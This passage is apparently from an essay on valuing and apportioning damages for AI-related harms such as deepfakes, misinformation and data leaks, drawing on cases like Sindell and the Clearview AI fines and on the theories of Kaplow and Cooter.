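Several parties usually contribute to a fake. Before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. The agency did not penalize the maker of the voice-cloning software.

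A court could try to work out each party's share by asking how much harm would disappear without it. Suppose a fake video reaches 1 million people but would have reached 10,000 if the platform had not recommended it. Suppose also that without the developer's software, the user would probably have switched to another company's, with only a 20 percent chance of giving up. All the harm would disappear without the user, 99 percent without the platform's recommendations, and 20 percent without the developer.

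These figures add up to 219 percent because the contributions depend on one another. Scaled to total 100 percent, they give the user a share of about 46 percent, the platform 45 and the developer 9. The 20 percent is a guess about what a stranger would have done, and the developer's share depends almost entirely on it.

The plaintiff may also have trouble collecting the money, because the user may be anonymous or broke and federal law usually shields the platform. If each party owes only its own share, the plaintiff might recover 9 percent of the loss. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes that when several parties control an AI agent, they should be jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Extending that rule to this video could make the developer pay for the whole loss, which seems hard to justify if the user could have made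 the same video elsewhere in five minutes.

Lior suggests *market-share liability* for cases where nobody can tell whose model produced a piece of text. California's supreme court created it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later and could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The court let them sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay 20 percent of the damages unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

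Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI because a few companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms will appear only after years. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except DES, partly because they ask whether the products are interchangeable. Unlike DES pills, chatbots are not interchangeable. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the most accurate chatbot got 4.4 percent of the questions wrong and the least accurate got 31 percent wrong.

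A court could multiply each company's market share by its error rate. In this invented example, the error rates are close to some of those in the test:

| Company | Share of use | Wrong answers | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 67% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 22% |

If the court divided damages by market share alone, careful company B would pay 30 percent and careless company C only 10 percent. The adjustment roughly reverses this, which gives both companies a better incentive to be careful. But the court would need error rates for every version of every model over the period the lawsuit covers. It would also need a way to count the use of models that anyone can download and run privately, since nobody keeps records of it.

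A plaintiff suing over the decline in trust in the news would first have to prove that AI caused it. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, and market shares would not help fill it. The doctrine in *Sindell* excused the women from naming the manufacturer, but they still had to prove that DES had caused their cancer.

### When users would pay for a product to disappear

Even if a plaintiff could prove all of that, an AI company would probably reply that the public must be better off with its products because hundreds of millions of people choose to use them. A study of social media shows why people's choice to use a product doesn't prove that they are better off with it.

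Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew the researchers might carry out their choices, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then asked how much the students would want if the other participants at their college had been asked to leave too, and finally how they would feel about switching off all the participants' accounts, including their own.

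| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving after the others have been asked to | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Switching off everyone's account | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference with a simple identity:

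value of using the product = value of the product's existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

Compared with nobody using TikTok, the average user is $79 worse off being the only person left out and $24 worse off using it along with everyone else. Using the app is therefore worth $55 to that user when everyone else is on it. People use it to avoid being left out, and their use makes things worse for anyone who stays off it.

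According to Brookings (2026), the $24 rises to $43 when the average includes students who don't use TikTok. Students wanted to be paid to have everyone's access to map apps switched off, and these apps do much less harm to people who don't use them, so the TikTok result is less likely to reflect a general dislike of technology companies.

The samples were small, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and only about half of the users the researchers approached were willing to take part. People who love the apps may have refused. The students asked about Instagram put the chance of the large shutdown at only about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely favored it more, so the students' doubt may have made the result too small.

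The same experiment could test AI products. Someone might pay $20 a month for a video generator because her competitors have one, yet prefer that nobody had one. But the experiment wouldn't produce a damages figure. The students' most common reason for staying on the apps was fear of missing out, which has nothing to do with accurate news, and a court can't make a company pay damages just because a lawful product exists.

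Hunt Allcott and colleagues came closer to measuring effects on information in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do so. Those who left felt a little happier and were less politically polarized, but they also knew less about the news. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook again seemed to know less general news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. To price Facebook's effect on public knowledge, a court would have to decide how to weigh knowing less true news against believing fewer false stories.

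### What people would pay for fewer falsehoods

A few surveys have asked about misinformation directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in South Korea asked 525 people whether they would pay more income tax for five years to fund a public fact-checking system. The average household would have paid about $9. This figure applies to one service during an emergency, and people might have paid a different amount for a more effective one.

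How much people would pay for protection from fake news also depends on whether they know how easily it fools them. Assenza, Cardaci and Huber found that people overestimate their ability to spot fake news, and that participants were willing to pay significantly more for protection after experiencing their own mistakes. A plaintiff would therefore want a survey to begin with a quiz on spotting fake news, and a defendant would object that the quiz frightens people. The plaintiff has the better argument if the quiz uses typical stories, because people who wrongly think they are never fooled will undervalue the protection.

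Economists can put a dollar value on the risk that AI will kill people without running a new survey. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. There is no official value for a true belief, so this method can't be used for misinformation unless the misinformation kills people.

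Government borrowing costs partly measure the value of local reporting. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) found that after a local newspaper closes, the area's governments pay 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest when they borrow, or about $650,000 for each bond issue. Lenders apparently expect more waste when no reporters are watching. Because taxpayers lose money, this harm is easier to claim than lost trust, but the plaintiff would have to show that AI caused the newspaper to close.

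### A sample survey question

A contingent valuation survey for this harm might ask:

> AI tools have made it cheaper to produce false news. A new national program would pay independent groups for five years to check widely shared stories and publish corrections. Researchers expect the program would reduce the number of adults who believe a typical false story from 20 in 100 to 15 in 100. Your household would pay a one-time tax of $60. Would you vote for or against the program?

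The wording follows the usual design rules, but respondents would disagree about what "false news" means. One may think of invented stories about vaccines and another of newspapers she considers biased, so the two would be voting on different programs.

Some people would also see the program as censorship and pay to prevent it. If 60 percent of households value it at $50 on average, and the other 40 percent would pay $40 to stop it, the average value is $30 − $16 = $14. The standard calculation assigns a value of zero to anyone who votes no, so it would give $30. This mattered much less in Alaska, because few people would have paid to stop tankers from being escorted.

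The fall from 20 to 15 in 100 is hypothetical, because no known program reliably achieves it. Anyone can understand how an escort ship stops a drifting tanker, but respondents may doubt that corrections work. If they do, they will vote on the effect they expect instead of the one described in the question.

Even a program that worked would remove only a quarter of the false beliefs in the example. If each household valued it at $30, the plaintiff might multiply by four to get the full loss, which would raise the total for 130 million American households from $3.9 billion to $15.6 billion. But respondents who barely distinguish between 2,000 and 200,000 birds may well offer about $30 for solving the whole problem too. The question also covers false stories that people wrote without AI, so the court would still need to know what fraction of the loss to charge to AI companies.

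### A sample repair budget

A court could avoid asking what accurate news is worth and charge for work that might restore it, as judges have done with abatement funds. This budget for the United States uses invented prices:

| Work | Quantity | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Local reporting | Two reporters in each of about 3,100 counties, at $80,000 each | $496 million |
| Verification | 1,000 fact-checkers, at $100,000 each | $100 million |
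| Provenance tools | Equipment and software for 5,000 newsrooms, at $10,000 each | $50 million |

The total is $646 million a year, or $3.2 billion over five years. Provenance tools attach a signed record to a photo or video showing which device or program made it and how it was later edited. Both sides could get quotes for these tools and check reporters' salaries. Britain already has a similar scheme, in which the BBC spends up to £8 million a year on about 165 reporters who cover local councils for other news organizations.

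Nobody has proved that this spending would restore trust. When trustees plant a marsh, ecologists can roughly predict how many shrimp will come, and the trustees can then count them. We can also predict how many corrections a thousand fact-checkers will publish, but we don't know how those corrections will affect what the public believes. In Canada, the videos about AI made people more doubtful of news without making them better judges of it, so a large education campaign could add to the damage.

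Each item also has its own uncertainty. Paying for corrections may produce more of them without correcting the claims that matter. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), a study of the Chinese social network Weibo, cites research showing that claims that take more effort to verify get less attention from volunteer fact-checkers. A flat payment for each correction would probably make this worse. Provenance records disappear when a website strips them from a file, and people used to seeing labels on fakes may assume that an unlabeled fake is real.

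Local reporting is probably the safest item. Evidence from municipal bonds suggests that it benefits people even if their trust in the media doesn't increase, but the harm from losing a newspaper doesn't prove that adding a reporter would reverse it. A court could reduce this uncertainty by funding reporters in a random half of the counties first, then comparing what residents of the two halves know about local affairs after two years. If residents of the funded counties knew no more than the others, the court could cancel the rest. This would be fairer to the defendant than charging for the whole plan without testing it.

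### Who could sue

An ordinary reader probably can't sue in federal court over less reliable news. It is a nearly perfect example of a *generalized grievance*, a harm that a plaintiff shares equally with everyone else, and federal courts dismiss lawsuits over such harms. State courts can be more lenient, but the special-injury rule in public nuisance cases leads to much the same result.

AI errors also harm publishers. The EBU found serious sourcing problems, including misleading attributions, in 31 percent of the AI answers. A newspaper that a chatbot names as the source of a false story can claim for damage to its reputation, as The New York Times did in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Any award would cover the newspaper's losses but not those of its readers or other voters.

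A state attorney general is the most plausible claimant. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a government can sue to protect the health and well-being of its residents in general. A state could argue that reliable information, like clean air, is part of its residents' well-being, but this would extend the doctrine considerably.

### What free-speech law allows

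The First Amendment would limit such a lawsuit even if the state could prove its loss. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The justices refused to treat false statements as unprotected merely because they are false. The exceptions, such as defamation and fraud, generally involve harm to identifiable people. A misleading answer about immigration or inflation usually doesn't defame or defraud anyone.

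Courts have protected publishers even when false information caused severe physical injuries. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a reference book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, partly because publishers who feared such claims might hold back useful books.

A chatbot's output may not get the same protection as a book. In the case against Character.AI, Judge Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled before a higher court could decide the question. Even if a chatbot's output is not speech, a person who posts an AI-generated video is still speaking, and so are the people who share it.

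In 2024, California passed a law that let anyone who received deceptive AI-generated content about an election sue for damages. The maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris challenged it, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. Letting nearly everyone sue solved the problem of finding a claimant, but it also made the law more threatening to people who post parody.

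The Constitution also limits the amount of damages. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a defamation case, the Supreme Court ruled that a private person can't recover presumed or punitive damages over a matter of public concern without proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A law that awarded every voter $10 for a carelessly false chatbot answer would similarly presume damage, so it would face a serious challenge. A plaintiff could argue that a company is reckless if it releases a chatbot it knows gets 30 percent of news questions wrong, but the company would reply that it did not know which answers were false.

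The state has a stronger case when it sues over how a company sells its product. Misleading advertising gets no First Amendment protection, so a company that promotes its chatbot as a reliable source of news when its own tests show otherwise can owe refunds and penalties. The New Hampshire fine also did not depend on the content of the calls, since the consultant's offense was falsifying the number they came from. But as with the states' deception claims against OpenAI, the penalties would not measure the public's loss.

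The European Union's Digital Services Act lets regulators fine companies without calculating how much less people know or trust as a result of the companies' failures. The act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. If a regulator shows that a company failed in this duty, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

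## How far the methods disagree and how accurate an award must be

European regulators can fine a company without working out what anyone lost, and several have fined the American company Clearview AI for the same conduct. Clearview copied photos of people's faces from social media and other public websites without asking them, and used AI to build a search engine from the photos. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. The Austrian privacy group noyb reports that Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos.

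### One database, seven amounts

Nobody knows how many people in each country are in the database, because Clearview did not record whose faces it collected. The table divides each fine, and the US settlement, by the country's whole population, so the actual amount per affected person is at least the figure shown.

| Source of the amount | Total | Per resident | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | €0.34 | Nothing |
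| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | £0.11 | Nothing, still in court |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | €1.90 | Nothing |
| France, 2022 and 2023 | €25.2 million | €0.37 | Nothing |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | €1.70 | Nothing |
| US class settlement, 2025 | About $52 million in company equity | $0.15 | Nothing, approval overturned |
| Illinois privacy law | No total | $1,000 or $5,000 per person affected | Nothing, no trial |

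European fines against Clearview AI are poor evidence of what Europeans lost. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that Italy and Greece imposed the same fine, although Italy has nearly six times as many people. This is probably because EU privacy law caps fines for serious violations at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company as small as Clearview, the cap is €20 million. France also started at €20 million, then added €5.2 million because Clearview had not complied with its order. JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024) reports the larger Dutch fine.

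Clearview maintains that EU privacy law does not apply to it (Fortune, 2024). In a joint investigation, the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) found that the company had "yet to pay a single euro" by April 2025. Clearview has fought only the British fine, of £7.5 million, in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to impose the fine, a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in 2025, and the Court of Appeal held a hearing in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026).

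Fines can take years to collect, even from wealthy companies. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay.

In the United States, lawyers for the people in Clearview's database settled for a 23 percent stake in the company because it had so little cash. *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) describes such deals as a new way to recover damages from companies that cannot otherwise pay. The stake was worth $51.75 million at Clearview's estimated value of $225 million. The Northern District of Illinois approved the deal in March 2025 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* and expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The average claim would have been worth $252 to $485 after lawyers'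 fees of 39.1 percent, whereas the whole stake, before fees, was worth 15 cents per American.

The Illinois privacy law would have allowed damages far greater than Clearview could pay. Awards of $1,000 each to 225,000 residents, less than 2 percent of the state's population, would have equaled the company's entire value, as would awards of $5,000 each to 45,000 residents.

### Pricing one leak

The Clearview amounts come from institutions with different powers, so they show little about the methods. Applying each method to the same hypothetical incident gives a fairer comparison.

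Suppose a chatbot company leaves one million users' conversations unprotected, and a thief copies them and posts them online. Blackmailers then take $20,000 from each of 1,000 users, who also become ill with depression or anxiety. The right compensation for each illness is another $20,000. The other 999,000 users suffer worry worth $10 each, so the total loss is about $50 million. A real court would not know this figure, and the $10 is especially uncertain.

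Most of the other amounts below come from cases and studies discussed earlier, with rounded exchange rates. Only the company's $2 million saving, the $2 repair cost, the 10 percent risk and the sliding scale are invented.

| Method | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take the company's gain | It saved $2 million on security | $2 million |
| Charge for repair | $2 per user to send warnings and search for copies, plus $300 of legal help for each blackmail victim | $2.3 million |
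| Charge for expected harm | A 10 percent risk of a $50 million loss | $5 million |
| Sliding scale of fixed sums | $1,000 each for 1,000 users, $100 for the next 99,000, $20 for the rest | $28.9 million |
| Assess each victim | 1,000 people prove $20,000 in blackmail losses and receive about £15,000 for a moderate psychiatric illness | $40 million |
| Survey, willingness to pay | $5 a month for a year | $60 million |
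| German award for loss of control | €100 each | $115 million |
| Survey, willingness to accept | $80 a month for a year | $960 million |
| Fixed sum as in Illinois | $1,000 or $5,000 each | $1 billion or $5 billion |

The highest total is 2,500 times the lowest. Much of this spread exists because the methods measure different things. The $2 million is what the company gained, and the $2.3 million is the cost of fixing the few things that can still be fixed. The $40 million leaves out everyone who was worried but not ill. The Illinois sums include a large premium that makes small cases worth bringing.

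The charge for expected harm is consistent with the $50 million loss, because every company that takes the same risk would pay the charge, including the nine in ten that have no leak.

Only three of the methods, the two surveys and the German award, are meant to value lost privacy for all one million users. Their estimates range from $60 million to $960 million, a factor of 16. Because these users had a right to keep their conversations private, a court that trusts surveys should use willingness to accept and start near $960 million.

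That figure is still unstable. In the experiment with Facebook profiles, showing people a list of lower prices cut their average valuation by 37 to 53 percent. A similar effect here would reduce $960 million to between $451 million and $605 million. The choice of one year is also arbitrary, since a conversation posted online may never be secret again. Using three years would triple both survey totals.

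The repair figure depends on which repairs people would actually use. If a plaintiff asks for a year of identity monitoring for every user at $10 a month, that adds $120 million. If only 5 percent of users sign up, the service costs $6 million. An American appeals court rejected a similar calculation in 1980, after the tanker *Zoe Colocotroni* spilled oil in Puerto Rico. The trial judge had awarded the price of replacing the dead sea creatures from biological supply companies. According to *Quantification of environmental damages in large-scale environmental disasters*, by Meschi, Kanabar and colleagues, the appeals court overturned this award because nobody would really buy the animals and put them in oily sand to die.

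Methods disagree widely outside privacy too. After Nicaragua damaged a wetland in Costa Rica, Costa Rica valued the environmental damage at about $6.7 million by adding up the value of what similar ecosystems provide. Nicaragua calculated $188,504 from the price of protecting an equivalent area until the wetland recovered. In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded $122,708, less than either figure. The judges decided to use whatever was reasonable in both methods, but Meschi and colleagues point out that the judges gave no guidance on how to determine what was reasonable.

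### Which amounts can be added together

A court can add two amounts if they cover different losses, but adding two measures of the same loss would make the company pay for it twice.

An award can usually include both repair costs and interim losses. Suppose the public values a pond at $1 million, and a polluter can restore it in a year for $600,000. If losing the pond for that year costs the public $50,000, the polluter owes $650,000. Adding the pond's full value would compensate the public for permanently losing a pond that it will get back. The US oil spill law allows repair costs and interim losses together, and so did the International Court of Justice in the Costa Rica case.

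The European fines on Clearview can also be added together, to the extent that each covers people in a different country. So can blackmail losses and compensation for illness, because returning a victim's $20,000 does not make up for months of depression.

A survey estimate of the total value of privacy should not be added to awards for individual distress, because people who say what they would pay to keep their chats private are probably thinking partly about blackmail and distress. In the invented leak, the 1,000 seriously harmed users lose $40 million, which averages $40 across all one million users. If respondents understand that risk and value it at its average cost, it accounts for $40 of the $60 they would pay. Adding the $40 million in individual awards to the $60 million survey total would then count two-thirds of the survey total twice. If the survey instead measured willingness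 to accept, the overlap would be $40 out of $960, or about 4 percent, which a court could reasonably ignore.

Researchers could reduce the overlap by telling respondents that anyone who loses money or becomes ill will receive full compensation separately. The survey would then measure only the rest of the loss. This works only if respondents believe the promise, and many may doubt that a company will pay. A legislature could instead entitle each victim to the larger of a standard sum and her proven loss, as Illinois does.

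Compensation and the company's profit can also overlap. US copyright law lets an author recover damages plus any profit not already counted in them. For the leak, taking the company's $2 million saving on top of $50 million in compensation would deter little more, because a company that always had to pay the $50 million would already want to prevent the leak.

### When an average is good enough

A court that has chosen one method must still decide how precisely to apply it. Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* that precision improves a company's behavior only to the extent that the company could know, when it chose its precautions, how much harm it might cause.

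Kaplow (2024) illustrates this with a careless driver who knows he might hit someone, but not whom or how much that person earns. Calculating the victim's exact lost wages after the accident can't change how he drove. If he expects courts to be right on average, he has the same reason to be careful whether they award the exact loss or the average loss.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company. Suppose it faces a 10 percent chance of a leak, which it could eliminate by spending $2 million on security. Half of such leaks cause $10 million of harm and half cause $90 million, depending on what the thief does with the leaked messages, and the company can't predict which.

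If the court measures the harm exactly, the company has a 5 percent chance of paying $10 million and a 5 percent chance of paying $90 million. Its expected payment is $0.5 million + $4.5 million = $5 million. If the court always awards the average of $50 million, the expected payment is 10 percent of that, also $5 million. The company buys the security either way, so spending $5 million on experts and court time to measure the exact harm would not improve deterrence.

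Now suppose the companies do know how much harm a leak would cause. A leak from a recipe chatbot would cause $10 million of harm and one from a therapy chatbot $90 million, and each chatbot has a 10 percent chance of a leak.

| | Recipe chatbot | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 million | $9 million |
| Expected payment if damages are exact | $1 million | $9 million |
| Expected payment if damages are average | $5 million | $5 million |
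| Should it buy $2 million security? | No | Yes |
| Does it, if damages are average? | Yes | Yes |
| Should it buy $6 million security? | No | Yes |
| Does it, if damages are average? | No | No |

With average damages, the recipe company spends $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm. If security costs the therapy company $6 million, the company doesn't buy it, although it would prevent $9 million of harm. With exact damages, the recipe company would not spend the $2 million, and the therapy company would buy the security.

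Measuring damages exactly is still worthwhile only if it saves more than it is expected to cost. When security costs $2 million, exact damages save $1 million because the recipe company can go without security. The company then has a 10 percent chance of a leak, and measuring the harm from a leak costs $5 million, so the expected cost of measurement is $500,000. Exact measurement is worthwhile in this case, but it would not be if each measurement cost $15 million, because the expected cost would be $1.5 million.

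A court could get most of the benefit more cheaply by using two averages, one for recipe chatbots and one for therapy chatbots. Kaplow expects the best legal system to be moderately accurate. It would distinguish between a car that hits a pedestrian and one that flattens some grass, because doing so costs little and drivers can anticipate the difference. For data leaks, a schedule could vary awards by the number of users and the sensitivity of the subject, which companies know in advance. It would not need to distinguish users who recovered in three weeks from those who took three months.

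Some companies don't know how sensitive their data is but could find out. The owner of a general chatbot, for example, could study a sample of conversations to see how many concern health or debts. More accurate damages give the owner a reason to do so, but only if the result might change whether it buys security for the data.

The two sides will often spend too much on precision if left to decide for themselves. A plaintiff will pay an expert $900,000 to raise an award by $1 million, and the company will pay another expert the same amount to lower it again. If their efforts cancel out, they have spent $1.8 million without changing the award. This is a good argument for standard worksheets and presumptions, such as the simplified federal procedure for small pollution claims. Courts nonetheless try to reconstruct the actual damage. In *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right*, Stein describes this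 as inefficient for deterrence, but he goes on to offer an economic justification for the rules of proof as a whole.

### When an average is not enough

The argument for averages assumes that the average is correct. Errors that make some awards too high and others too low cancel out over many cases, but an error that makes every award too high does not. In the invented leak, the average loss is $50 per user. If courts always used $960, a company with a 10 percent chance of a leak would expect to pay $96 million for $5 million of expected harm. Measuring each victim's loss more carefully might not fix this, because the error comes from the choice of method. Money for accuracy would be better spent on a few careful studies of the average than on thousands of trials.

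Overcharging matters most when a company can avoid the charge only by withdrawing a useful product. Suppose a free chatbot for people in crisis is worth $20 million a year to its users, earns its owner $1 million, and causes $3 million a year of harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Society is better off with the chatbot, but even accurate damages would leave the owner losing $2 million a year, and it would shut the service down, because it pays for all the harm and receives little of the benefit. Exaggerated damages would put more such products at risk. A legislature could respond with a subsidy or a lower charge, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate how useful their products are.

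Paying everyone the average can also undercompensate the people harmed most. If a court gives all one million users $50, the total is right and the company has the right incentive, but a woman who lost $20,000 to blackmail and became ill receives only $50. Kaplow argues that this matters because compensation works like insurance. An extra dollar helps someone who has just lost $20,000 more than someone who has lost nothing, so people who don't know in advance whether they will be harmed would prefer payments that match their losses. He notes that this reasoning may not apply to non-financial losses such as grief.

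Many people would reject that exception. If a company's carelessness made someone ill, she has a claim to compensation for the wrong, whether or not she would have bought insurance against the illness. A court can respect that claim without weakening deterrence by awarding about $40,000 to each of the 1,000 seriously harmed users and $10 to everyone else, which totals the same $50 million. Only those 1,000 users would need individual hearings.

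The Clearview settlement gave ten shares to each claimant from Illinois, five to each from California, New York or Virginia, and one to each from anywhere else. Illinois residents had stronger legal claims, so some difference was probably fair. But everyone who had agreed to the deal on behalf of the class came from one of those four states. In July 2026, Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, overturned the approval because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who got one share. Without such negotiation, the appeals court could not tell whether the ten-to-one ratio was fair. It had no fundamental objection to payment in equity.

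### Prices and sanctions

Some conduct doesn't call for an accurate charge. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. A toll that charges trucks for the wear they cause is a price, while the penalty for drunk driving is a sanction.

A price has to match the harm because people will compare it with what they gain, but the exact size of a sanction matters less as long as it is attached to the right conduct. Suppose the law requires the $2 million security system, and a company without it has a 10 percent chance of a leak and a fine. If the company is sure to pay when fined, any fine above $20 million makes buying the system cheaper than risking the fine. Fines of $50 million and $500 million lead to the same decision, so a regulator does not have to choose between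 survey estimates of $60 million and $960 million.

Cooter's rule, as summarized in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, is that officials should use a sanction when they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm in each case, and should set a price and let people decide when they can measure the harm but don't know the best behavior. Leaving a database of private chats open to anyone fits the case for a sanction. The case for a price fits few of the harms in this field, because officials often know neither the right design for a companion chatbot nor the harm a particular design causes.

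Cooter also explains how to tell whether a law has created a price or a sanction. A price varies with the harm but not with the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually does the opposite. Illinois's fixed sums are sanctions by that test, since they rise from $1,000 to $5,000 when a violation is reckless or intentional and do not depend on the size of the loss. The $5 billion in the invented leak is therefore a threat meant to secure compliance, and a court should not treat it as an estimate of what users lost.

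Large sanctions can also make companies withhold harmless products, as Google apparently did with its selfie feature in Illinois. A rough amount is acceptable only if legislators define the prohibited conduct precisely.

The equity settlement with Clearview worked more like a price, because the company could have carried on with its business and the people in its database would have gained if it grew. Two of them objected that this tied their payment to the expansion of the practice they had sued over. Hamilton replied that they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate, and that legislatures should decide whether to forbid those practices.

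European regulators have already decided that the practice is illegal, so their fines did not need to match the harm. But a €200 million fine would deter Clearview no more than a €20 million one if the company expected to pay neither. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail if prosecutors take up the case and win. In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred Clearview from giving most private companies access to its face database, without anyone having to put a value on people's privacy.
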